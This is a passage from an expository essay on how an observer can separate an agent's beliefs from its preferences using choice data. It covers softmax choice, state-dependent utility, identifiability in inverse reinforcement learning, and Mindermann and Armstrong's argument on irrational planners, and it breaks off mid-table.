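Mu and colleagues describe two people whose choices would be hard to tell apart. One has weights of 0.8 and fairly noisy choices. The other has weights of 0.008, so evidence hardly affects her beliefs, but she acts on tiny differences with great precision. If both start with an even prior and see six marked balls, the first puts the chance that the cage is A at 80% and the second at 50.3%, but they would choose A 95% and 97% of the time, respectively. After four marked balls, both would choose A 66% of the time.

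Rawat and Rust cite the study as showing that people's mistakes in such experiments come from their beliefs. That is hard to establish from choices alone, as the example of the two people shows. It helps to ask people what they believe. Holt and Smith had 46 people report the probability of each cage, using a payment scheme that paid the most on average for honest reports.

Written reasoning can also help locate a mistake. Mu and colleagues gave the same kinds of problems to several versions of ChatGPT and read their working. GPT-3.5 often ignored the prior, while GPT-4 generally identified Bayes' rule as the right method but made algebraic errors.

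### Agents that are still learning

The Californian students never found out whether they had guessed correctly, which limited what they could learn during the experiment. Outside the laboratory, people usually learn whether they were right, and their beliefs change while the observer is watching.

Suppose a listener has always played folk music and has never tried jazz. She plays folk five times, tries jazz once, and then plays jazz four more times. Two observers both start out thinking it equally likely that jazz is worth 2 more to her than folk or 2 less. Assume one try tells her which is true, and she chooses by the softmax rule with α = 1. One observer assumes she knew her tastes all along, while the other allows for her learning them.

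| Choices seen so far | Chance she prefers jazz, assuming fixed beliefs | Chance she prefers jazz, allowing for learning |
|---|---|---|
| Folk five times, jazz once | 0.03% | 50% |
| The same, then jazz four more times | 50% | 99.97% |

Before she tries jazz, her choices reflect what she expects to like. If those expectations are unrelated to her real tastes, the choices are equally likely under both explanations, so they aren't evidence for either. The observer who assumes her beliefs are fixed counts them as evidence that she dislikes jazz, and the four later choices only cancel this out. The observer who allows for learning needs to know only that she hadn't tried jazz before, not exactly what she expected.

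Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated an observer who wrongly assumed that a learning agent's behaviour was fixed. The agent learned by trial and error to cross a five-by-five grid with two rewards and a hole, and the observer had to identify its utility function from 25 candidates. Even after seeing 181 of the agent's attempts, the observer did only slightly better than the 4% expected from guessing. The earliest attempts misled the observer most, and later ones were more informative because the agent's behaviour became more stable.

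This supports the common practice of letting people rehearse a task before researchers record them. But an observer who models the learning can also infer preferences from the early attempts. Giles and Chan describe an agent with two actions, one of which usually produces an apple and the other a banana. An agent that doesn't know this chooses at random at first. If it gets an apple and then repeats the same action, it probably likes apples. This inference works even if both actions produce apples and bananas equally often, although an agent that knew the odds were equal would always choose at random and reveal nothing about its tastes.

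In another test, Giles and Chan designed four utility functions under which an experienced agent behaves identically. The observer could still find the right one by watching a less noisy learner over 500 attempts. On the grid, however, an experienced agent revealed more than a learner when choices were precise, and less when they were noisy. An observer who allowed for learning usually did well even when it got the details of the learning rule wrong. All of these agents were simulated, and people may learn in ways that none of the tested rules resemble.

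Sometimes the observer wants to know how the agent's beliefs changed as well as what it values. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2022) studies this question using records of liver transplants. In a contextual bandit problem, the agent sees the features of each new case, chooses an action and learns from the result, but its choice doesn't affect which case comes next. Here the features describe the patients and the available organ, and the action is choosing which patient receives it. Doctors' views about which features matter have changed over the decades.

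Hüyük and colleagues assume that the value of an action is a weighted sum of these features and that the agent learns the weights from experience. With a single feature x, suppose the agent's belief about its weight is a bell curve with mean μ and variance v. After a result r, whose noise has variance σ², the new mean is

$$\mu'=\frac{\mu/v+r\,x/\sigma^2}{1/v+x^2/\sigma^2}$$

The denominator is also one divided by the new variance. Suppose the agent starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then sees three cases, each with x = 1, σ² = 1 and a result of 2. Its estimate rises to 1, then 1.33, then 1.5. The estimate moves less each time because the agent becomes more certain.

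The observer can't reconstruct these beliefs with Bayes' rule alone, because the records include the cases and choices but not r, how good the agent judged each result to be. Hüyük and colleagues therefore sample possible series of results and beliefs that fit the choices, use these samples to improve their estimates of the true weights and the agent's starting belief, and repeat. They also offer a version that drops Bayes' rule and assumes only that behaviour changes smoothly.

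One suggested use of the method is to check whether medical guidelines work. If a guideline tells doctors to consider two new features, the estimated weights over the following years could show that doctors adopted one and ignored the other. The weights would not show why, because doctors' choices could look the same whether a feature's weight rose because they learned that it predicts survival or because they came to care more about the patients who have it.

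## Telling beliefs apart from preferences

The transplant doctors may have changed their beliefs or their values. The same doubt arises with any record of choices, and a longer record may not settle it. The question of identification is whether even unlimited data would uniquely determine the agent's beliefs and utilities. Rawat and Rust describe it as a foundational problem for both economists and computer scientists.

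### Why choices alone fix neither

Whether an agent is exact or follows the softmax rule, its choices depend only on the differences in expected utility between its options. An observer can therefore learn at most those differences from choices made in one situation. The differences depend on both the agent's beliefs and its utilities, and many combinations of the two produce the same differences, so the observer can't tell from these choices which combination is right.

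Suppose the observer knows that α is 1 and that the agent values the café at 4 and a closed market at 2. The agent goes to the market on 88% of days, so the market's expected utility must be 2 higher than the café's, or 6. If the agent gives the market a probability p of being open and values an open market at v, then pv + 2(1 − p) = 6, so v = 2 + 4/p. Nina, who is 50% sure that the market is open and values an open market at 10, Omar, who is 90% sure and values it at about 6.4, and someone who is 10% sure and values it at 42 would all produce this record.

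The difference between Nina and Omar matters as soon as their circumstances change. In the table, both are exact agents who fully trust a sign saying the market is open.

| Situation | Market's worth to Nina | Market's worth to Omar | Nina goes to | Omar goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sign, café worth 4 | 6 | 6 | Market | Market |
| No sign, café worth 8 | 6 | 6 | Café | Café |
| Sign says open, café worth 4 | 10 | 6.4 | Market | Market |
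| Sign says open, café worth 8 | 10 | 6.4 | Market | Café |

They differ only when the sign is up and the café is serving something worth 8. An observer can therefore separate beliefs from preferences by watching people choose with different information and alternatives. But this comparison assumes that lunch at the café is equally good whether the market is open or closed.

### Utilities that depend on the hidden state

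Without that assumption, two agents with different beliefs can agree on every choice, whatever they see. Take an agent with belief b and utility function U. For each hidden state s, choose any positive factor c(s), multiply the utilities in that state by it, divide the belief by it, and rescale the beliefs so that they add up to one:

$$\hat U(s,a)=c(s)\,U(s,a),\qquad \hat b(s)=\frac{b(s)/c(s)}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_s \frac{b(s)}{c(s)}$$

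Expected utility multiplies belief by utility, so c(s) cancels. Every action's expected utility is divided by the same Z, so the ranking of actions stays the same.

New evidence doesn't help. Bayes' rule multiplies both agents' beliefs in state s by the same likelihood O(s, o), so the factor cancels again:

$$\sum_s \hat b^{\,o}(s)\,\hat U(s,a)=\frac{1}{Z_o}\sum_s b^{o}(s)\,U(s,a),\qquad Z_o=\sum_s\frac{b^{o}(s)}{c(s)}$$

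If both agents maximise expected utility exactly and the hidden state stays fixed, they make the same choice after every observation. They also agree on whether to look at all, because the differences between their beliefs and utilities also cancel in the expected utility of a whole plan.

The next table applies this to the agent that began with a belief of 0.2, using a factor of 1/4 when the market is open and 1 when it is closed.

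| | Original agent | Rescaled agent |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the market is open | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Café and market on a day when the market is open | 4 and 10 | 1 and 2.5 |
| Café and market on a day when it is closed | 4 and 2 | 4 and 2 |
| Expected utility of café and market before looking | 4.00 and 3.60 | 2.50 and 2.25 |
| After seeing the light on | 4.00 and 5.43 | 1.75 and 2.38 |
| After seeing the light off | 4.00 and 2.28 | 3.63 and 2.06 |

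Lunch matters only a quarter as much to the rescaled agent on market days, perhaps because the stalls hand out free samples. Before looking at the light, both agents choose the café. After looking, both choose the market if the light is on and the café if it is off.

The rescaled agent can look quite ordinary. Adding the same amount to every option's utility in one state also leaves choices unchanged, so the observer can add 3 to both utilities on open days. The café is then worth 4 every day, and the market is worth 2 when closed and 5.5 when open. With these two options, an exact agent that gives the market a 0.2 chance of being open and values an open market at 10 will always choose the same way as one that gives it a 0.5 chance and values it at 5.5.

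Improving the café's lunch until it is worth 5 would distinguish those two agents, because only the one that values the market at 10 would still go to the market after seeing the light on. It would not distinguish the original agent from the one in the table, because for the agent in the table the better lunch would also be worth only a quarter as much on market days.

### What noise adds

Softmax agents with these utilities do behave differently. With α at 1 and the light on, the original agent goes to the market 81% of the time and the rescaled one 65%. The softmax rule gives two lists of values the same probabilities only if the lists differ by a constant, a fact Skalse and Abate rely on. The rescaling shrinks the gap in value between café and market by a factor of 1.6 before the agent looks, 2.3 if the light is on and 1.1 if it is off. No single change in α could make up for all three,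 so an observer with a long enough record of their choices could tell the agents apart.

This works only if the noise is the same size in every situation, because the observer uses the noise as a unit of measurement. If the rescaled agent's α were 1.6 before looking, 2.3 with the light on and 1.1 with it off, the two agents would again be indistinguishable.

Such a pattern is plausible if the noise represents passing tastes that the observer can't see, as in Rust's model. If everything about lunch matters a quarter as much on market days, a passing desire for a walk may matter a quarter as much too. The factor then cancels from both the tastes and the rest of the utility. An observer who uses softmax noise to separate beliefs from utilities therefore needs a reason to think the noise doesn't depend on the hidden state.

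### From bets to beliefs

Decision theorists faced this problem when they tried to define belief and utility in terms of choices. In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey proposed starting with an event that the person doesn't care about, such as the fall of a coin. If she prefers a book to a pen but doesn't mind whether she gets the book on heads and the pen on tails or the other way round, she must think heads and tails equally likely.

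An observer can measure an agent's utilities using a coin that the agent believes is fair. If she is indifferent between tossing the coin for the best or worst of three meals and having the middle one for certain, the middle meal's utility is halfway between the other two. Repeating this produces a utility scale. Suppose the best meal is worth 10 and the worst 2, and she is indifferent between a guaranteed meal worth 3.6 and a gamble that gives her the best meal if the market is open and the worst if it is closed. Her belief p that the market is open must satisfy 10p + 2(1 − p) = 3.6, so p = 0.2.

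Leonard Savage published a method in 1954 that doesn't need a coin. If a person would rather win a prize when the market is open than the same prize when it rains, she thinks an open market is more likely than rain. Savage set out axioms for preferences among all plans of this kind, which he called acts. He proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms behaves as if maximising expected utility, with some probability for every event. The utilities are unique apart from their zero point and unit, and given those utilities, the probabilities are unique.

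Both calculations assume that a prize is equally good whichever event delivers it. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, objects that Savage's axioms don't imply this and that no choice could refute it. The assumption is a convention, and without it the rescaling above produces infinitely many other priors that fit the same preferences. An observer could tell from someone's choices if they preferred soup to ice cream only on cold days, but not if their preference was merely stronger on those days. Ramsey could reply that the prize is the meal together with the state of the market, but to put "this meal on an open day" and "this meal on a closed day" on one scale, the observer would need to offer gambles in which a coin toss decides whether the market opens.

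Robert Aumann raised the objection in a letter to Savage, using the example of a man whose wife is seriously ill. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, gives a numerical version. A woman's husband is paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, and she privately believes he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. An insurer offers her a policy that pays $100,000 if he doesn't. She thinks the policy has a 90% chance of paying out, but she would pay at most $10,000 for it, because money would mean much more to her if he were well enough to enjoy it with her.

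An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers will conclude that she thinks he has a 90% chance of recovery. Her choice fits her real belief only if a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers. That ratio is extreme, but a much smaller one would also mislead the observer. If she thought his chances were even and a dollar were worth three times as much to her if he recovered, the observer would put her belief at 75%.

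Savage agreed that the problem was serious but replied, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along." Some theorists have since argued that it is harmless, because every rescaled pair predicts the same choices among bets. Tsakas answers that people often want to know the belief for purposes other than predicting bets. For example, the husband's employer might use the wife's estimate to decide whether to renew his contract.

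Karni adds a case in which the wrong pair also gives wrong predictions. If an insurer misjudges a client's beliefs and utilities, and new information then calls for a new policy, the client may accept a policy that no longer gives them a reason to take care. This doesn't contradict the proof above, because the proof assumed the agent can't influence the hidden state, and an insured person often can.

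### When the observer knows the beliefs

Some ambiguity about an agent's preferences remains even when the agent sees the state and knows what every action does. Each day, Rosa leaves home by a left-hand path to the harbour or a right-hand path to the park, and eats lunch where she arrives. She usually goes right. Two different sets of preferences would lead to the same choices. She may be indifferent between the paths and value lunch at 4 by the harbour and 6 in the park, or she may not care where she eats and value the left-hand path at 4 and the right-hand one at 6.

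In 1999, Ng and colleagues described a general way of moving utility between an action and what follows it, known as potential-based shaping. The observer assigns any number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state and changes the utility function to

$$U'(s,a)=U(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(s')\right]-\Phi(s)$$

The agent gains the potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. The intermediate terms cancel along any route, so only the potentials of the start and the end remain. A potential of 4 for the harbour, 6 for the park and zero elsewhere turns the Rosa who likes lunch in the park into the Rosa who likes the right-hand path.

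Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, determine exactly how much freedom this leaves. For softmax agents with soft values, every utility function that produces the observed choice probabilities C(a; s) has the form

$$U(s,a)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\log C(a;s)+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right]$$

and any function V will do. The choices fix the first term, while the observer can set V as they like in each state. A problem with ten states therefore has ten free numbers, however long the record.

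If the environment never changes, any of these functions predicts Rosa's choices equally well. But if roadworks swap the two destinations, so that the left-hand path leads to the park, a Rosa who likes eating in the park will go left, while one who likes the right-hand path itself will still go right. The functions were equivalent only because the right-hand path used to lead to the park. A function that includes the park's value in U(home, right) still assigns that value to the right-hand path after the swap.

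One solution is an anchor, an action whose utility the observer knows in every state. The formula then gives one equation per state for the unknown V, which is enough to solve for it. Economists commonly create an anchor by setting the utility of one action, such as staying at home, to zero in every state. This assumption is convenient but may be false. It also doesn't rule out the rescaling of utilities across hidden states, since zero multiplied by any factor is still zero.

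The other solution is to watch Rosa after the roadworks too. If she preferred right by 2 before the swap and prefers left by 2 after it, she cares about the lunch and not the path. If she prefers right by 2 both times, she cares about the path instead. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are generally enough to identify the utilities up to a constant, if the agent has the same utilities in both and the observer knows the noise level. The environments may differ in their transitions or in how heavily the agent discounts the future, but they must differ enough that the only shaping term that could go unnoticed in both is a trivial one that treats every state alike.

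The utilities can be recovered only up to a constant, however much behavior is observed, as *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also notes. A more practical problem is that when two environments are nearly the same, small errors in the estimated choice probabilities become large errors in the utilities.

An observer can infer an agent's preferences better by choosing the environments in which it acts. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) show that the number of environments needed then grows only logarithmically with the problem's size and the required precision. They set aside differences between utility functions that represent the same preferences and focus on differences that another experiment could detect.

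All these results assume that the agent knows how each environment works. If Rosa hasn't heard about the swap, she will go right, hoping to reach the park, and the observer will conclude that she prefers the right-hand path. Watching an agent in several environments can reveal its utilities only if the observer knows what the agent believes about each environment.

### What it costs to separate them

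The simplest way to supply the missing beliefs is to assume rational expectations, meaning that people believe the true probabilities. If the market opens on 90% of days, this assumption gives the right answer for Omar and the wrong one for Nina. People might learn the true probabilities from those who went before them, but Charles Manski, whose arguments An, Hu and Xiao review, pointed out that this fails if the world has changed since or if people see only part of what happened to their predecessors. An, Hu and Xiao also cite survey evidence that people misjudge how long they will live. In that research, the mistake led young people to save 30% too little and retirees to spend their savings 15% too slowly.

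An observer who can vary the options and the information needs no such assumption in a case as simple as the market. Suppose the café's menu changes from day to day, and its lunch is worth the same to the agent whether or not the market is open. Before looking at the light, Nina and Omar both switch from the market to the café when lunch there is worth more than 6. With the light on, Nina switches at 8 and Omar at 6.3. The light triples the odds that the market is open, so for Nina the two switching points give

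$$(v-2)\,p=4,\qquad (v-2)\,\frac{3p}{1+2p}=6$$

which has the single solution p = 0.5 and v = 10. The same calculation recovers Omar's 0.9 and 6.4. The price is a set of assumptions about the café, the closed market and the light, which the agent must understand as the observer does.

Outside the laboratory, observers have to rely on variation that already exists. They can use it with an exclusion restriction, which is an assumption that some factor affects one part of the problem and not another. For example, a weather forecast might change the chance that the market is open without changing how good its food is. An, Hu and Xiao (2021), in *Dynamic decisions under subjective expectations*, use related assumptions to identify both preferences and beliefs about how the state changes, without assuming that those beliefs are accurate.

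A 2018 working paper sets out what an observer needs to separate an agent's beliefs from its preferences. The observer must know the discount factor and the distribution of the noise, set the utility of one action to zero in every state, and assume that beliefs don't change over the recorded period. If the agent has a final decision date, its choices shift as that date approaches, even though its beliefs and preferences stay the same. The observer can use those shifts to infer the beliefs.

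The observer also has to know some of the beliefs beforehand. With three possible income levels, six consecutive periods are enough if the observer knows what the agent expects to follow from one action at one income level, and four are enough if the observer knows this for the same action at all three levels. An and colleagues explain that some such assumption is unavoidable because different starting points satisfy their equations equally well.

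When there is no final date, choices don't shift over time, so the observer needs an extra state variable instead. The agent must forecast this variable correctly, the variable must move independently of the other state variable, and its effect on utility must be linear. An and colleagues call this less restrictive than an exclusion restriction, since the variable may affect utility. The observer must still know all the agent's beliefs about one action.

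One study applied the method to American women's decisions about whether to work, dividing household incomes into low, medium and high. The women appeared to overestimate the chance that a low income would rise and the chance that a high one would fall. In a simulation that gave them accurate beliefs, women with low and medium household incomes worked more and those with high household incomes worked less. These findings depend on assumptions about noise, utilities and known beliefs, not all of which can be checked against a record of choices.

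### Asking people what they believe

Researchers can also ask people what they believe. Wang (2014), in *Dynamic Implications of Subjective Expectations*, used survey answers about life expectancy to study adult smokers. In estimating how long they would live, people gave less weight to smoking and their own health than mortality records warrant, and more to age, race and how long their parents had lived. When the model included these beliefs, smokers seemed to care more about their health and look further ahead than in a model with rational expectations. If an observer assumes that smokers fully know the risks, some behavior that comes from ignorance will look like indifference to health.

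Beliefs reported in surveys can also improve predictions. In *Subjective Mortality Risk and Bequests*, Gan and McFadden (2004) found that a model of older Americans' saving predicted their later wealth better when it used their own survival estimates instead of standard life tables. Testing predictions is a useful check because a model with the wrong beliefs can still fit the choices it was built on, but is less likely to predict new ones.

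The main limitation is that few surveys ask for probabilities, and researchers can't question people in historical records. Answers may also be careless, so experimenters often pay for accuracy. This works when people have no stake in the event, as with the bingo cages, but not for the paralysed man's wife. Under a standard scheme that pays less the further her forecast is from what happens, she would maximise her expected utility by reporting a 90% chance of recovery, because she would rather have the money if he recovers than if he doesn't.

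Tsakas shows that no payment scheme can separate a person's beliefs from their preferences. Each belief a person could report amounts to a bet, and two people with different beliefs can rank the bets the same way. They would then give the same report, so at least one of them would be misreporting their beliefs.

*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) proposes asking about a different event. Suppose the husband enters a drug trial without knowing it, and a coin toss decides whether he gets the drug or a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she no longer cares which one he got, so the observer can pay her to say honestly how likely it is that he got the placebo if he recovers, and how likely it is if he doesn't.

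Say she puts the chance that he got the placebo at 20% if he recovers and 60% if he doesn't. The overall chance of the placebo is 50%, so if r is her probability that he recovers, 0.2r + 0.6(1 − r) = 0.5, and r is 0.25. By Bayes' rule, her probability that he recovers on the placebo is 0.2 × 0.25/0.5, or 10%, which is what she believed before anyone mentioned a trial. If no trial is under way, the observer can tell her that a doctor has predicted recovery and that there is an even chance the doctor is a charlatan.

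Instead of assuming that she doesn't care whether her husband recovers, the method assumes that she doesn't care which pill he took, a much safer assumption. It also assumes that the drug has no side effects she would mind and that she updates by Bayes' rule, although Tsakas suggests correcting for biased updating with extra data. Someone has to question her, so the method can't separate beliefs from preferences in a record of past choices.

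Repeated choices can also separate beliefs from preferences. Lu (2019), in *Bayesian Identification*, proves that an observer can identify beliefs and state-dependent utilities from how often people choose each option under two levels of information, if one level is strictly more informative than the other. Tsakas objects that this requires many independent observations, which don't exist for a single event such as one man's recovery.

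An older approach, due to Jacques Drèze, looks at what people do to influence the event. For instance, the effort someone puts into making the market open is evidence of how much they want it open. Many theorists have thought that beliefs can be told apart from preferences only when people can influence the event, but Baccelli (2019) disputes this in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*.

### When attention is costly

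Rationally inattentive agents present the same trade-off in another form. Maya, from the earlier example, goes to the market on 80% of the days when it is open and 40% of those when it is closed. In the standard model of a choice with costly information, her odds of choosing the market on a given day are

$$\frac{P(\text{market}\mid s)}{P(\text{café}\mid s)}=\frac{P(\text{market})}{P(\text{café})}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{U(s,\text{market})-U(s,\text{café})}{\lambda}\right)$$

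where λ is the cost of a unit of information. P(market) is how often she expects to go there overall, so it depends on how often she thinks the market opens. The earlier estimate that an open market is worth about 6.4 to her assumed that she put this at one day in two. With other beliefs, the same behaviour gives other answers.

| Maya's prior belief that the market is open | Inferred cost of information, λ | Inferred worth of an open market |
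|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.9 | 10.8 |
| 0.50 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 0.75 | 1.6 | 4.9 |

In *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, Kristensen and Zhu (November 2026) proved how much an observer can recover without knowing the agent's prior. Their model includes features, such as prices, that the agent knows before acquiring more information. With enough variation in the observed data, the observer can identify the systematic parts of the payoffs and the information cost, whatever the prior is. If people don't also differ in ways the observer can't see, the observer can identify the prior as well.

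Real people differ in such ways. In that case, Kristensen and Zhu can identify the prior only by assuming that it isn't too far from the true probabilities, a weaker version of rational expectations.

### Why uncertain decisions can reveal more

Although uncertainty can make preferences harder to infer, it can also make them easier to infer, as Laidlaw and Russell (2021) prove in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*. They study inverse decision theory, in which an observer infers how someone weighs one kind of mistake against the other by watching them make many separate yes-or-no decisions. Their main example is an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack.

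Let c be the loss from treating a patient who isn't having a heart attack and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat one who is. If q is the probability of a heart attack given the patient's test results, treating has an expected loss of c(1 − q) and not treating has an expected loss of (1 − c)q. Treating whenever q is at least c therefore minimizes the expected loss. A doctor who treats everyone above a 10% risk and nobody below it regards a missed heart attack as nine times as bad as a needless treatment.

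A doctor's values affect decisions only when the diagnosis is uncertain. If every test were conclusive, q would always be 0 or 1, and all doctors would treat exactly the patients who were having attacks, wherever their values lay between the extremes. Laidlaw and Russell prove that in this case no method can reliably estimate c with useful precision, whatever the sample size.

For an optimal decision maker, their theorem says how many cases the observer needs. Suppose that cases fall just above the threshold, between c and c + ε, with probability at least pε, and just below it, between c − ε and c, with at least the same probability. Then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate will be within ε of c, as long as the number of cases m satisfies

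$$m\;\ge\;\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{p\,\varepsilon}$$

This is because the observer needs to see only one decision in each of those two intervals. The chance of missing a given interval m times in a row is at most (1 − pε)^m, which is below δ/2 for this m.

The same theorem applies to the market. An exact agent that values an open market at 10 goes there when the market's chance of being open is above 0.25. If that chance is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across days, p is 1, and 185 days are enough to locate the threshold within 0.02 with 95% confidence. The inferred value of an open market would then be between 9.4 and 10.7.

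To estimate c closely, the observer needs to see cases in which the chance of a heart attack is just above the doctor's threshold and others in which it is just below. If every patient had an even chance of a heart attack, the doctor would be as uncertain as possible in each case, but the observer would learn only whether c was above or below one half.

This is consistent with the earlier argument, because Laidlaw and Russell assume that the observer knows the true probabilities and that the doctor acts on them. Suppose instead that a doctor overestimates the odds of a heart attack by a factor of two and treats once the risk seems to reach 10%. The true risk at that point is about 5%, so the observer will conclude that this doctor considers a missed attack 18 times as bad as a needless treatment, when the real figure is nine. The threshold depends on both the doctor's beliefs and the doctor's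 values, so the observer can infer the values only by knowing the beliefs. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that in practice the observer rarely knows even the true probabilities, though statisticians have many ways to estimate them.

The theorem also covers some imperfect decision makers, such as a hurried doctor who considers only blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows which information the doctor ignores, about the same number of cases is enough. If not, the observer may still recover c under a further technical condition, but each halving of the error takes four times as many cases instead of twice as many.

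Laidlaw and Russell suggest using such thresholds to test for discrimination. If a doctor requires a higher risk of heart attack before treating uninsured patients than insured ones, the doctor may value the two groups differently. But a doctor who valued them equally and wrongly thought the uninsured were less likely to have heart attacks would make the same decisions.

Duraj (2018), in *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility*, considers an employer who sees applicants from two groups that are equally likely to do the job well. The employer may hire more from one group because of a mistaken belief about its ability or because of a preference for its members, and hiring rates alone can't distinguish the two. Duraj shows that an analyst can detect mistaken beliefs from repeated choices and records of how things turned out, but only if the analyst sees the employer choose from many different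 sets of options, which ordinary hiring records seldom provide.

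## When the agent's rationality is unknown or wrongly modelled

To tell beliefs from preferences, an observer usually has to know how the agent plans, but nobody has a full description of how a real person plans. If the observer tries to infer this along with the person's utilities, the result is ambiguous, and watching the person in new environments may not resolve the ambiguity.

### One smoker, five explanations

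Suppose an observer knows exactly what Fred, the smoker who wishes to quit, does in every situation. He smokes at work, for example, and throws his cigarettes away at night. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong asked how an observer could divide such a policy π into a planner g and a utility function U. The pair explains the policy if g(U) = π. Each pair in the table explains everything Fred does.

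| Planner | Utility function | What would serve Fred if this were right |
|---|---|---|
| Gives in to cravings | Prefers not smoking | Help with quitting |
| The same planner, reversed | Prefers smoking | More cigarettes |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate utility | 1 for whatever Fred does, 0 for anything else | Leaving him alone |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate utility | −1 for whatever Fred does, 0 for anything else | Making him do anything else |
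| Follows a fixed list of actions | 0 for everything | Nothing in particular |

A reversed planner acts on any utility function as the original planner would act on the negative of that function. If the observer also negates Fred's utilities, the two changes cancel and his predicted behaviour stays the same. In the lunch example, an agent that maximises utility chooses a café worth 4 over a market worth 3.6. An agent that minimises utility makes the same choice if the café is worth −4 and the market −3.6.

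The planner with the fixed list ignores utilities, so it fits Fred's behaviour whatever utility function it is paired with. Watching Fred on holiday wouldn't help, because the list can include whatever he does there. Rosa's two paths to lunch were a milder case because the observer knew how she planned, so swapping the destinations showed which she cared about.

An assistant that doesn't know which utility function is right can't choose a policy that guarantees a small loss. Suppose the best policy for U is worth 10, the worst is worth 2, and the assistant chooses one worth 7. If U is right, the assistant loses 3. If −U is right, the best available policy is worth −2 and the assistant's is worth −7, so it loses 5. The two losses add up to 8 whichever policy the assistant chooses, so one of them must be at least 4. Mindermann and Armstrong cite Everitt and colleagues for the general result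 that, for every policy, there is some utility function under which the loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

### Whether simplicity can pick the right pair

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. They prove that the strange pairs are nearly as simple as any pair that explains the behaviour.

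Take the simplest pair (g, U) that explains the policy π, and let K be its length. Running g on U produces π, so a program for the pair becomes a program for π with a few extra instructions. A few more instructions define a planner that returns π whatever the utilities are, and attach a utility function that is zero everywhere. If the extra instructions have a total length of at most c, then

$$K(\text{fixed list},\,0)\;\le\;K(g,U)+c$$

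The same steps work for the planner that takes the action with the highest immediate utility, paired with a utility function that gives 1 to the actions in π and 0 to the rest. Negating both the planner and the utility function turns this pair into one whose planner takes the action with the lowest immediate utility. The same two negations turn any sensible pair into its reverse, so the complexities of those two pairs also differ by at most c.

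The program that generates the "list" of Fred's actions may be quite short. If the shortest way to generate his behaviour is to simulate a man with cravings who would rather not smoke, the program can run that simulation and keep only the actions.

The proof depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has the code "0" and everything else has a very long code, so Mindermann and Armstrong assume a reasonable language, in which the extra instructions are short. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

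A small difference in length can also matter more than the theorem suggests. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so an explanation that is 20 bits shorter is about a million times more probable. The theorem allows the sensible pair to be the simplest of all and the fixed list to be 20 bits longer, in which case simplicity would strongly favour the sensible pair.

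The argument therefore also requires the sensible pair to be much more complex than the strange ones, which Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture is the case. They point out that a full account of human error has to be very detailed. In anchoring experiments, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. But those details are already part of the behaviour, so the fixed list has to contain them too.

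Their better argument is that people disagree, both between and within cultures, about what counts as an error. In one experiment, some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. If the distinction between Fred's mistakes and his preferences depends partly on who is judging, describing it takes information that Fred's behaviour doesn't contain. This makes the conjecture plausible, though it is hard to test without first defining what counts as a sensible pair.

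### What could rule out the wrong pairs

People often agree when they judge one another's wishes and mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions and compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows purely from statements about what is.

One candidate is to assume that people are nearly rational. This excludes the planner that always does what Fred likes least. But it favours the pair in which Fred wants whatever he does, since that makes him perfectly rational.

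Another approach is to allow only a few kinds of planner. Evans and colleagues considered only walkers who were unbiased, Naive or Sophisticated, which excluded fixed lists and reversed planners. The observer can then infer both the bias and the preferences, but only if the real planner is one of the allowed kinds or close to one.

Evidence other than Fred's choices could help too, though asking him what he wants isn't enough by itself. His answers are also behaviour, and the fixed list can include saying "I wish I could stop". Unlike his answers, evidence about how his brain produces the behaviour could show that he isn't following a fixed list. Someone would still have to decide which processes count as wanting. In an essay on modelling errors, Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a pilot who reflexively hits back when attacked. Whether the blow reveals his values may depend on the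 mental processes that came before it, which a video doesn't show.

### Learning the planner from examples

An observer could also learn the planner from cases where the person's goals are already known. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests this with simulated agents in small mazes. Its motivating example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An observer who knows that people underestimate how long tasks take won't conclude that she wanted to miss it.

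The researchers simulated twelve agents. Of the first six, one planned perfectly, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident, one was underconfident, and two were time-inconsistent, one in each of the ways described earlier. The other six were the same agents with softmax noise. The observer modelled the agent's planner with a neural network that took a maze and a utility function as input and produced a policy, so it could adjust either the network or the utilities until the policy matched the agent's behaviour.

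Because of Mindermann and Armstrong's result, Shah and colleagues added assumptions. They always assumed that an agent plans the same way in similar mazes. In one method, the observer also knew the agent's utilities in 7,000 of 8,000 mazes. In another, the observer knew none of the utilities but started with a network trained to plan perfectly. It then adjusted the network and its estimates of the utilities together.

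Each score in the table is the percentage of the maximum utility that a machine would earn if it planned perfectly using the inferred utilities. The last column shows how often each method predicted the perfect planner's actions after the walls had moved.

| Method | Score, all twelve agents | Score, perfect planner | Actions predicted, perfect planner |
|---|---|---|---|
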